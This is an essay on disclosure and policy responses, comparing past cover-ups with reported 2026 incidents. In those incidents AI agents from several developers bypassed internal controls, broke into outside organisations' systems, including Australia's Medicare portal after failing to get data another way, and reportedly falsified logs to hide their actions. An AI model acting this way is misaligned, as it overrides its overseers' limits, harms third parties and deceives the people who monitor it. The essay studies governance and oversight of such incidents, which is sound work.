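Anthrax also occurs naturally in livestock, so the official story was believable. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found it plausible after interviewing Soviet health officials in 1986, but he later led the team that disproved it. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the city's southern edge, and livestock had died further along the same line. The zone matched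 the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. No foreign laboratory could detect a local cloud of spores from its own country, as Sweden did with Chernobyl's fallout within days.

By the time this proof appeared, defectors had revealed the Soviet programme behind the accident. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that it included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes. The programme violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors.

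In September 1992, American, British and Russian officials met in Moscow and issued a trilateral statement on these violations. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia said that it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and dissolved the department responsible. It promised to provide information about the dismantling on request and invited foreign experts to help investigate an institute in St Petersburg. The three governments set up working groups to review ways of monitoring compliance.

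These were political promises, not treaty obligations. They covered the whole weapons programme, which the defectors had done far more than the accident to expose. Two years later, a British minister told parliament that the governments were still in discussions (Hansard, 1994). Years afterwards, the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas still called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They thought Russia might have kept parts of the programme.

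A wider attempt to add random site visits to the convention also failed. The United States left the talks in 2001 (Klotz, 2019). An American official had earlier complained to the Los Angeles Times (1992) of a "20-year Soviet violation", but the site visits would have applied to every member of the treaty, including the United States. Portside reports that Russia blocked agreement on more modest measures in December 2024.

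### Where each condition fails

Harm that crosses borders is nearly necessary for an international response, because states have little reason to sign a treaty about damage that stays in one country. It was present for Chernobyl, SARS and tobacco, the three cases that reached the fifth grade. But it isn't sufficient. The emissions behind the Exxon climate case affect every country, yet exposing the cover-up led mainly to lawsuits in one. Cross-border harm doesn't predict domestic rules either, since the *Exxon Valdez* spill led to new ones although it polluted only American waters.

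Several cover-ups revealed a defective rule, and governments often repaired it. For example, the old health regulations covered only three diseases, and European authorities rarely checked what carmakers told them. But the TEPCO scandal exposed a defect that was just as plain, because the nuclear regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the government didn't move it for another decade. Sverdlovsk is an even clearer failure, because the Soviet Union had broken a treaty that gave nobody the means to check compliance.

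How much each reform demanded of the government may explain the difference. A promise to report nuclear accidents requires almost nothing of a government until an accident happens. Moving the regulator out of Japan's trade ministry would have taken power from the officials who were drafting the response. Inspections for biological weapons are intrusive and often inconclusive because, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* points out, ordinary pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries have equipment and expertise that could also serve a weapons programme.

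Having a reform proposal ready best fits the outcomes in the table. Six cases produced lasting new rules within about ten years of the exposure or accident, and in all six somebody had drafted or planned a reform beforehand. But a draft clearly isn't enough, since Congress had debated oil spills for 14 years without passing a law. The House of Representatives had passed a climate bill in 2009 that never reached a vote in the Senate, and the 2015 revelations about Exxon didn't revive it. An available draft may also weaken the rules, as the looser standard for cracks did in TEPCO's case.

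Hindsight may also bias this comparison. Experts draft reforms for most known hazards, and historians look for those drafts when they know a law passed. Hardly anybody searches the archives for unused plans when an exposure changed nothing, so the "no" entries in the table are less certain than the "yes" entries.

Officials who gain by blaming their predecessors have a motive to use the exposure of a cover-up. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, in *Crisis exploitation* (2009), compared 15 crises and described the aftermath as a contest over what happened, why, and who was responsible. Officials and their critics each try to escape blame and gain political strength, and also to defend or advance the policies they favour. A leader can therefore lose office while the policy survives, or the reverse.

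An exposed cover-up hurts incumbents because it discredits their account of events. It threatens the policy only if critics can also persuade people that the rules were at fault, as well as the people who lied. TEPCO's top executives resigned, and the ministry could present their departure as much of the remedy. Volkswagen's chief executive resigned too, but the retests showed that many other brands' cars were also polluting heavily, so blaming one company was no longer enough.

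Being able to blame predecessors is neither necessary nor sufficient for reform, though Gorbachev is the clearest example of a leader who gained from it. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act without a new government blaming an old one. Boris Yeltsin's government had good reason to blame the Soviet regime for the weapons programme, but still left much of the programme unexplained. Yeltsin was in an awkward position because he had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk when the anthrax escaped.

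Most of the stronger responses also involved an outside body that could act without permission from those who had lied. WHO publicly contradicted the Chinese government, American regulators threatened to keep Volkswagen's new models off the market, and a court forced the tobacco companies to hand over their files. By contrast, TEPCO's strongest outside critic was a prefecture with no authority over the ministry, and no inspectorate could enter Sverdlovsk. DuPont is the exception. The EPA was independent of the company and could fine it, but was slow to limit PFOA. The CIA's silence about Mayak shows that an outside body also needs a motive to act.

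The combination of a draft reform and an independent body seems the most promising explanation, but it's only a hypothesis. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only ten cover-ups. With so few cases, some combination will nearly always fit the outcomes, especially if the person classifying the cases already knows how they ended.

### The cover-ups missing from the table

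The table includes only cover-ups that were eventually exposed, and some of them nearly stayed hidden. In 1971, ten people caught smallpox near the Aral Sea, apparently after a Soviet weapons test, and three of them died. The outbreak became widely known only in 2002.

Cover-ups become well known only if they are exposed and then remembered. Suppose, as an invented example, that officials and companies conceal 200 accidents, that 40 of these come to light and that 8 of the 40 lead to new rules. Historians then write about those 8 and about 4 others that drew a lot of attention. Two-thirds of the famous cases led to reform, but only a fifth of the exposed cases and 4% of all the cover-ups did. Whenever reform makes a case more memorable, the famous cases will make reform look more common than it is.

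Whatever exposes a cover-up may also cause the reform that follows. Fallout over Sweden revealed the Chernobyl accident and gave other governments a reason to want a treaty. A leak that spreads less is easier to hide and to ignore. Even a complete list of exposed cover-ups would therefore overrepresent large, visible disasters that would have drawn a strong response even without a cover-up.

The open disasters have a similar problem. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in Natural Resources and Environment, describes a pattern of crises followed by legislation. Its examples are the pollution at Love Canal, which led to the Superfund law; the Bhopal gas leak, which led to a law on informing communities about chemicals; and the *Exxon Valdez* spill. All three are famous partly because a law followed. None of the many smaller spills of 1989 and 1990 led to its own law.

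Japan's search of company records in 2007 produced a rare set of less carefully selected cases, because the regulator's order determined what came out, rather than a journalist's sense of a good story. The 97 irregularities that companies reported did not reduce the regulator's confidence in its inspection system. Famous cases almost certainly overstate the effect of a typical exposure, but these cases may understate it, since many were probably minor and few were leaked.

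## AI incidents of 2026 that were disclosed early, late or under press questioning

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from at least four companies broke into other organisations' computer systems, and the companies differed widely in how soon they told anybody. Historians can rarely compare a disaster that was hidden with a similar one that was promptly reported, but these incidents came close to allowing that comparison.

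An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, without a person approving each one. The agents in these incidents came from OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta (the owner of Facebook). They were taking tests or doing research for their developers, not working for criminals. The known harm was far smaller than at Chernobyl or in Beijing, so a strong political response would come more from fear of what might happen next, or from how the companies behaved, than from the damage.

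| Developer and victim | Break-in | Developer knew | Public heard | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role later that month | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Late July at the latest | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
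| OpenAI: Australian government sites | 19 June (Medicare portal) | By 12 August | Late September | The Australian government |

The time between a break-in and its disclosure is a poor measure of candour, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, although failing to notice for months is also a fault. Anthropic went public at least three months after its earliest break-in, but may have done so within days of finding out. OpenAI told Australia after 83 days, when it had known for at least four weeks.

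### The companies that disclosed quickly

In July OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). OpenAI had concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), so it went public within 11 days.

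OpenAI had less choice than this suggests. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew who was behind it, and as the victim it had a reason to look for the attacker. If somebody else had traced the agents to OpenAI first, the company would have seemed to be hiding its involvement. The Soviet government was in a similar position once Sweden had measured the fallout from Chernobyl.

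On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Similar break-ins by one of Meta's models were public by mid-September.

Members of Congress had been debating stronger controls since OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. By 16 September, one member had introduced a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Senators were also considering a "duty of care" that would require companies to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent their systems from causing harm. One version would let the commerce secretary demand evidence of these steps.

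Legislators made these proposals before the public knew of Google's break-ins or the one in Australia, so neither delay gave them the idea of a reporting duty. But the proposals can't be credited to prompt disclosure alone. Outside researchers had by then identified further incidents that they attributed to OpenAI's agents, which gave Congress reason to suspect that the companies weren't reporting everything. These were also only proposals, which are much easier to make than to pass into law.

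### Google and the Wall Street Journal

Google's case is the closest to an exposure. In May, Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a security test run by Irregular, an outside contractor. The model was supposed to attack a fictional company in a closed environment, but a real company had the same name and the environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Irregular says it notified all the relevant AI companies in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal learned of them, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

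The incidents at Anthropic and Google were unusually similar. Each company's models had entered three organisations' systems. The same weaknesses in Irregular's tests led to incidents at several companies, and Irregular says it told them all at about the same time. Anthropic announced its incidents that month, while Google waited seven or eight weeks and spoke only when a newspaper had the story.

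Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. According to Sabin, the model stopped once it detected that it was inside real companies' systems. This is a reasonable defence, because a public announcement would have protected hardly anybody if the victims knew, the test had been fixed and Irregular had warned the other developers. The defence is weaker if Google contacted the victims only shortly before the story appeared, but the date of contact isn't public.

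It also leaves out Congress, which was considering in August and September whether to make AI companies report such incidents. Its members could judge the need for a law better if they knew how often the incidents occurred. When each company decides which break-ins to disclose, legislators see only part of the total, and the earlier calculation of hidden incidents suggests how large the missing part could be.

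The exposure doesn't seem to have hurt Google much more than disclosure hurt Anthropic. Sabin stressed that Google had been one of the few developers not to have disclosed a break-in, so its silence became part of the story. But Google was the latest of several companies to have the same kind of accident, and readers may have found it less shocking than the first. Within about a week, reporters had a bigger story from Australia. Nyhan found that competing news reduces the chance of a presidential scandal, and it may have helped Google too.

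Responsibility for the break-ins was also hard to assign. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each had different expectations of how tests with internet access would run. An official who wanted to punish somebody would first have had to decide whether the contractor or the developer was at fault. Responsibility for the public silence was easier to assign, because Google could have spoken at any time after Irregular's notice.

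### What American law required

Google may not have broken any rule by keeping quiet. As Merken and Scarcella explain, no single federal law is aimed at companies that develop advanced AI, and companies have no general duty to disclose alarming behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Existing disclosure duties mostly concern investors or personal data.

Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The four days count from that decision, not from the incident or its discovery. A break-in at three other companies during a test is unlikely to matter much to the finances of a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet. The rule also doesn't apply to privately owned AI companies, however serious the incident.

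All 50 states have laws on breaches that expose certain kinds of personal information, and federal laws add duties for industries such as healthcare and finance. Because these laws protect people whose data has leaked, an AI agent that enters a company's systems, looks at technical files and leaves may trigger none of them, even though its developer has lost control of it.

California's new law goes further by requiring AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess certain risks, including the risk that their technology could escape human control. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which is small for companies of this size, but the law gives outsiders a published standard for judging a company's conduct.

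The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that deceives consumers, for example by hiding known weaknesses while claiming that its AI is safe. This gives companies an incentive to say little about safety, because the more detailed their promises are, the more easily the commission can catch them breaking one.

### The Medicare breach

The best-documented delay concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute and then broke into Medicare's statistics portal. On 23 November 2026 a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the response, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what followed:

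- On 19 June the agent entered the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.
- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- On 11 September the agency's staff noticed the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
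- On 15 September the agency confirmed that its system had a security flaw.
- On 19 September, nine days after the email, the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident publicly within the following week. The agent had entered at least three government systems besides the portal, and the premier of New South Wales said an agent had also accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics bureau. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information. Albanese later called the direct implications minor.

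OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to an address meant for security tips from the public. It had not contacted a minister or the national cyber security coordinator. This was a strangely casual choice for a company whose own agent had broken in. The email presented the matter as a "security vulnerability". *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), published by the incident tracker Bot Mutiny, cites a Guardian report that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

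After OpenAI's late notice, the government added delays of its own. Some were justified, because the agency had to check that the flaw was real and begin repairing it, and announcing an unrepaired flaw can invite others to use it. But news of a break-in by a foreign company's AI took nine days to reach the officials responsible for national cyber security, which is a long time. The messages also show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

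### Delay without proof of intent

The documents prove that OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the breach, but not that anybody meant to hide it. Staff had an enormous number of runs to review and may have needed time to work out what the agent had done and whose systems it had entered. The choice of inbox fits a security team that treated the breach as a routine technical report and didn't realise it was a diplomatic problem.

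The wait looks worse because OpenAI was reporting on another break-in at the time. On 26 August it published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had known of the Medicare breach for at least two weeks by then, and OpenAI didn't write to Australia for another two. The same people may have been too busy with the first incident to deal with the second, but OpenAI had just seen how seriously governments took such break-ins.

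HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's summary, adds that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice. Nothing made public so far establishes that Altman knew of the breach by then, but if he did, his silence at that meeting would be much harder to excuse than a slow email.

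There is also evidence against a cover-up. OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach before any journalist had asked about it, and offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. Nobody in Australia seems to have noticed the agent, so the simplest way to keep the breach secret would have been to send nothing. Government staff evidently thought the company might go public on its own. The case is therefore a delayed disclosure and, on current evidence, not a concealment. In the Volkswagen case, by contrast, prosecutors could point to a script that supervisors had approved to mislead the regulator.

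The delay could do harm even if nobody meant to deceive. OpenAI knew of a flaw in a government system for a month while the people who could repair it did not. HeadTopics reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now, with AI, take about 10 hours. Even if his figures are rough, a month seems a very long time to leave a flaw unreported.

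OpenAI apologised on 29 September and admitted that it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again in October to a parliamentary inquiry into AI. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they did not currently have to notify anybody, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A new Australian law already required firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, but the companies said it did not require the developer of the intruding agent to report it.

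A company may welcome such a law for selfish reasons as well as public-spirited ones. Under voluntary reporting, a candid company can look more dangerous than a competitor that discloses less, as Google did for several weeks.

### What Australia decided, and what it will only consider

On 10 November Albanese announced that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered in September. He told reporters that these included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but in accepting Recommendation 3 the government agreed only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

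The government made a firmer promise in a separate announcement that day, saying it would legislate six obligations for companies at the forefront of AI. The companies would have to report incidents rapidly, maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of models, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these obligations.

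| Measure | Status after the announcements |
|---|---|
| Six obligations, including incident notification | Promised; bill planned for 2027 |
| New AI safety regulator with "significant penalties" | Promised |
| Companies covered, reporting deadline, size of penalties, start date | Undecided |
| Legal protection for companies that report incidents or near misses | To be explored |
| Criminal penalties for extreme breaches of the rules | To be considered |
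| Offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | To be considered |

Some news coverage blurred these categories. HeadTopics, for example, lists the creation of a criminal offence among the accepted recommendations, although the review asked only for options. The possible offence would apply when a company's model does harm that the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. Albanese didn't directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws.

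Legal protection for reports would encourage a company to admit an incident early, but the threat of prosecution would give it a reason to wait for legal advice. China's campaign against SARS gave local officials a similar reason to delay reporting by making them personally responsible for cases in their area. The government could reduce this conflict by punishing failure to report more severely than the incident itself. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the announcement of the six obligations didn't address how officials may use what companies tell them.

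OpenAI has faced no penalty in Australia. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and hadn't opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argued that the law would treat a human hacker differently. He wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". His university has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI, which if anything would discourage him from criticising the company.

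The government hasn't released the full review. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, and Marles said the review found Australia's existing protections to be very good, which outsiders can't check. The title of the *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) indicates that the review concerned the government's own arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident. The government therefore chose how much the public would learn about its own performance, and some of its internal delays became widely known only through the documents released two weeks later.

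By the start of December 2026, Australia's response had clearly reached only the first of the five grades, attention. It will reach the fourth, new domestic rules, if parliament passes the promised law. The government expected to publish more details by the end of the year.

### How much the delay added in Australia

Australia planned a stronger response to the Medicare breach than any that visibly followed Google's break-ins. Albanese had already confirmed in July, two months before OpenAI's email, that his party would try to legislate national AI standards for AI companies and data centres, so OpenAI's delay does not fully explain the stronger response. After Chernobyl, SARS and the diesel scandal, too, exposure helped a reform that somebody had already planned.

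The breach may have changed the standards. On 25 September experts were still describing mandatory reporting as something the new rules might include, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). By November the government had promised it. Without the earlier drafts, we cannot tell whether officials added the duty because of OpenAI or had always intended it.

The victim also mattered. Gemini entered the systems of three private companies that few voters had any connection with, whereas nearly every Australian has dealt with Medicare. The agent apparently saw no patient records, but Medicare's name was enough to make the story frightening. The government was both victim and legislator, so it didn't have to wait for an injured company to complain.

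Australia's relations with the AI companies were already tense. It had refused to relax its copyright law to let OpenAI and Anthropic train models on local works without paying. Both companies also had partnerships in huge data centres that needed government approval, which gave officials leverage that most countries lack. American regulators had similar leverage over Volkswagen because they could withhold approval for its new models. But Australia also stood to lose from a quarrel. Economists expected its data-centre boom to be worth A$150 billion by 2030, and the government wanted companies to train their models there, partly to gain more influence over them.

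The Medicare breach was also one of several incidents. By late September Australians could have read about others involving Hugging Face, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In October the government had to take several of its websites offline for urgent repairs after foreign researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. The repairs had nothing to do with OpenAI's conduct, but they probably made AI security seem more pressing in the weeks before the announcement. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes global unease after a "string of hacking incidents" and does not single out the late disclosure.

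In its statement of 10 November, the government called the incident "unacceptable" and the disclosure "inadequate". Of the six promised obligations, only rapid notification clearly addresses the second complaint. Rules on security controls and risk management would make sense even if OpenAI had disclosed the breach on the day it found it. Independent evaluation is harder to classify. An agent escaping its developer's control is a good reason for outside tests, but so is a month's delay in disclosure, because the government can no longer count on the company to report problems.

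If OpenAI had instead written to the right officials on 13 August, Australia would still have had a planned law, an AI break-in at its best-known public service and many similar cases in the news. It would probably still have considered a reporting duty, since members of Congress were considering one before they could have known of OpenAI's delay in Australia. But ministers would have found it harder to argue that voluntary reporting had failed, and OpenAI could have cited its own conduct as evidence that such reporting worked.

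## Would a leaked AI incident move states further than one disclosed promptly?

Australia responded to OpenAI's late notice by planning a national law. An international agreement is harder to get because governments with something to hide must also consent to it. No government appears to have been caught hiding an AI accident from other states, so the arguments about leaks are based on older disasters and on how states reacted to the break-ins of 2026.

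### Why a leak might do more

Suppose a newspaper obtains files showing that a developer lost control of an AI agent and hid this for a year. The files are evidence that governments can't rely on voluntary reports, which gives them a reason to demand inspections, much as European authorities retested diesel cars after Volkswagen's fraud. If the agent also broke into computers abroad, the governments there can complain that nobody warned them, as Sweden did after Chernobyl.

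A leak would very likely discredit voluntary reporting, but prompt disclosure can also partly discredit it. Branch (2026) wrote *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* for the campaign group Public Citizen nine days after OpenAI announced its role in the attack. Even without a cover-up to cite, he objected that AI developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents, and he wanted Congress to consider mandatory reporting. A leak would add more to the case for inspections, because a company can also lie in a mandatory report.

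Inspections are the hardest thing for states to agree on. Swedish scientists could measure Soviet fallout from Stockholm, but the best record of what an AI agent did is usually on its developer's computers. The victim may have records too, as Hugging Face did. If it doesn't, inspectors would need access to systems that governments regard as strategic assets, and a leak wouldn't make a government more willing to open them to a rival. States failed to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons even after defectors revealed the Soviet programme.

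A foreign government's grievance may not lead to a treaty either. Australia's complaint was about OpenAI, not the United States government, and Australia could plan to deal with the company through its own laws. A treaty is more useful when the victim can't enforce its laws against the culprit, such as a foreign military laboratory.

### Why a leak might do less

An accused government can deny the story. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents which attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to hide their actions. If logs are unreliable and human hackers use similar methods, a government can claim that someone else was responsible. The Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak survived for about 15 years because it was hard to disprove. Officials can also classify the facts, particularly if a military or intelligence agency was running the system.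 Legislators who have seen the evidence then can't discuss it in public.

Rivals may also use a leak to assign blame. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, as Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026). By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all acknowledged break-ins by their own agents. Bessent concluded that American companies had to stay ahead because their technology was the best defence. Leaked files revealing a hidden Chinese accident would fit this argument and might do more to speed up the AI race than to start negotiations.

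An agreement on AI accidents would also achieve little without the United States and China, so a leak might expose a government whose consent is essential. The Soviet Union signed the nuclear notification treaty within five months of Chernobyl, but the treaty only committed it to warning other countries about future accidents. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). If Chinese officials suspected that American spies were behind a leak, they would probably be even more wary of a proposal that followed it.

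### A company's secret and a government's secret

When a company hides an accident from its own government, the government can demand documents, prosecute the company or pass a law, though it may not want to, as Japan's trade ministry showed in the TEPCO case. Because none of these steps needs another country's consent, a leak about a company is more likely to produce national rules than a treaty.

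When a government hides an accident from other states, no higher authority can force it to open its files. A leak gives those states a better reason to gather intelligence, restrict trade or negotiate, but it gives them no new powers. Many of the government's own voters may accept the secrecy if they think it protected the country from a rival.

A government may also be silent because its companies haven't told it about an incident. For this reason, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, thinks the United States and China would both have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on when to notify each other.

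An invented example shows why the order matters. If companies report 70% of serious accidents to their government, and the government passes on 70% of those reports, the other state learns of only 49% of the accidents. A treaty that made the government pass on every report would raise this to 70%. Any further improvement would have to come from domestic law.

### When concealment would produce the stronger response

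Concealment leads to a stronger response on average than prompt disclosure only if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *D*.

Here *q* is the probability of exposure, *L* is the chance that an immediate leak would lead to a binding measure, and *D* is the chance that prompt disclosure would. The discount *d*, between 0 and 1, accounts for the weaker effect of a late leak.

Suppose the chance of a binding measure is 25% after a leak and 10% after prompt disclosure, and the discount is 0.8. Concealment is then at least as likely as disclosure to lead to a binding measure only if the chance of exposure is 50% or more (0.10 / (0.8 × 0.25)). If the chance of exposure is 30%, concealment leads to a binding measure 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.25), compared with 10% for disclosure. But someone who looked only at exposed cases would see binding measures follow 20% of them, twice the rate for disclosed accidents.

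These numbers are invented, and real ones can't be estimated from the older cases because most of the reforms had causes besides the exposure. If a leak raised the chance of a binding measure only to 12.5%, a cover-up would have to be certain to leak to produce the same chance as prompt disclosure. The chance of exposure is also unlikely to be high for the accidents that matter here, because companies and governments have most reason to hide the ones they expect to keep secret, and they announce many of the others themselves.

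Delay could matter more for AI than for most hazards. Developers replace their models so often that a company can dismiss last year's accident as a problem with an obsolete system. If a leak lost half its effect with each year of delay, it would keep only 0.4 of that effect after about 16 months. Beyond that point, a concealed incident in this example would move states less than one disclosed promptly, even if it were certain to leak. Volkswagen's software stayed secret for much longer, about nine years. But the tobacco companies' documents remained useful for decades, partly because they showed how the companies dealt with governments. Files that expose a habit of lying to regulators should therefore lose their effect more slowly than files about one faulty model.

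The formula also leaves out the harm done while an accident is secret. Suppose a binding measure would prevent 50 serious accidents. If exposure is 60% likely, concealment raises the chance of the measure from 10% to 12%, which prevents one more accident on average. One extra accident during the secrecy would cancel this advantage. That could easily happen, because other developers can't correct a weakness they don't know about. In 2026, for example, the same flaws in one contractor's tests led to break-ins by several companies' models.

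In AI safety, a "warning shot" is a limited accident that alerts others to a greater danger. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, expects deadly mistakes by military AI to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". If governments do learn this slowly, hiding the smaller mistakes is especially harmful because it removes chances to reconsider before the catastrophe.

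### National bills and an older plan for talks

The break-ins that companies disclosed quickly prompted legislators to act. On 21 July, OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, and two days later members of the House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills, according to Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. The AI Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors cited the attack, would require developers of some powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act includes incident reporting and independent audits, but it built on a June draft that predated the attack. Both bills concern national law, as did all of Branch's demands a week later.

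In September, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The plan predated the summer's break-ins. The Los Angeles Times traces it to talks in California in 2023, when Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. That November, the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

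President Trump's administration at first showed little interest in continuing these talks. That changed in spring 2026, when both governments were alarmed by how well Anthropic's new model Mythos could break into computer systems. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two countries agreed to new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They agreed two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and their alarm was about what Mythos could do, not about a hidden accident.

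The break-ins may still have influenced the channel's purpose. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Chinese officials who had considered runaway AI theoretical in 2024 could now read about real examples, most of them public because companies or victims had disclosed them. This is modest evidence that disclosure can help diplomacy without a scandal.

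### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The White House announced the channel on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Each has one sentence about the channel, and neither commits a government to report anything. The statements also use different names for the subject, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

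In mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either government should do after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Bessent had said only that each side should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate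 regulations for safety purposes".

The US and Chinese governments had scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In early December it was unclear what, if anything, had come of it. The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, so a trade dispute could disrupt it. On 4 December, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of building a "technological iron curtain" with its controls on chip exports (Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*).

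The channel doesn't yet reach the fifth grade, international obligations, because it is still a political promise. It resembles the voluntary guidelines on nuclear accidents that existed before Chernobyl, although those at least described what states should report. After a major AI accident, negotiators could turn the promise into a duty faster than they could create one from nothing.

### Which incidents a state would report

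The specialists VOA interviewed disagree about where to set the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

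In 2026, Triolo's threshold would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, but not the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, which was in neither country. Chan's would probably have covered none of the known break-ins, because none is known to have done such serious harm. With a low threshold, governments would learn about dangerous behaviour before it hurt anybody, but they could also get so many alerts that officials stopped paying attention.

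Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, but the two can look alike to the victim. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria and an agreed way to respond, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. An early call could prevent that mistake, but a leak months later would come too late.

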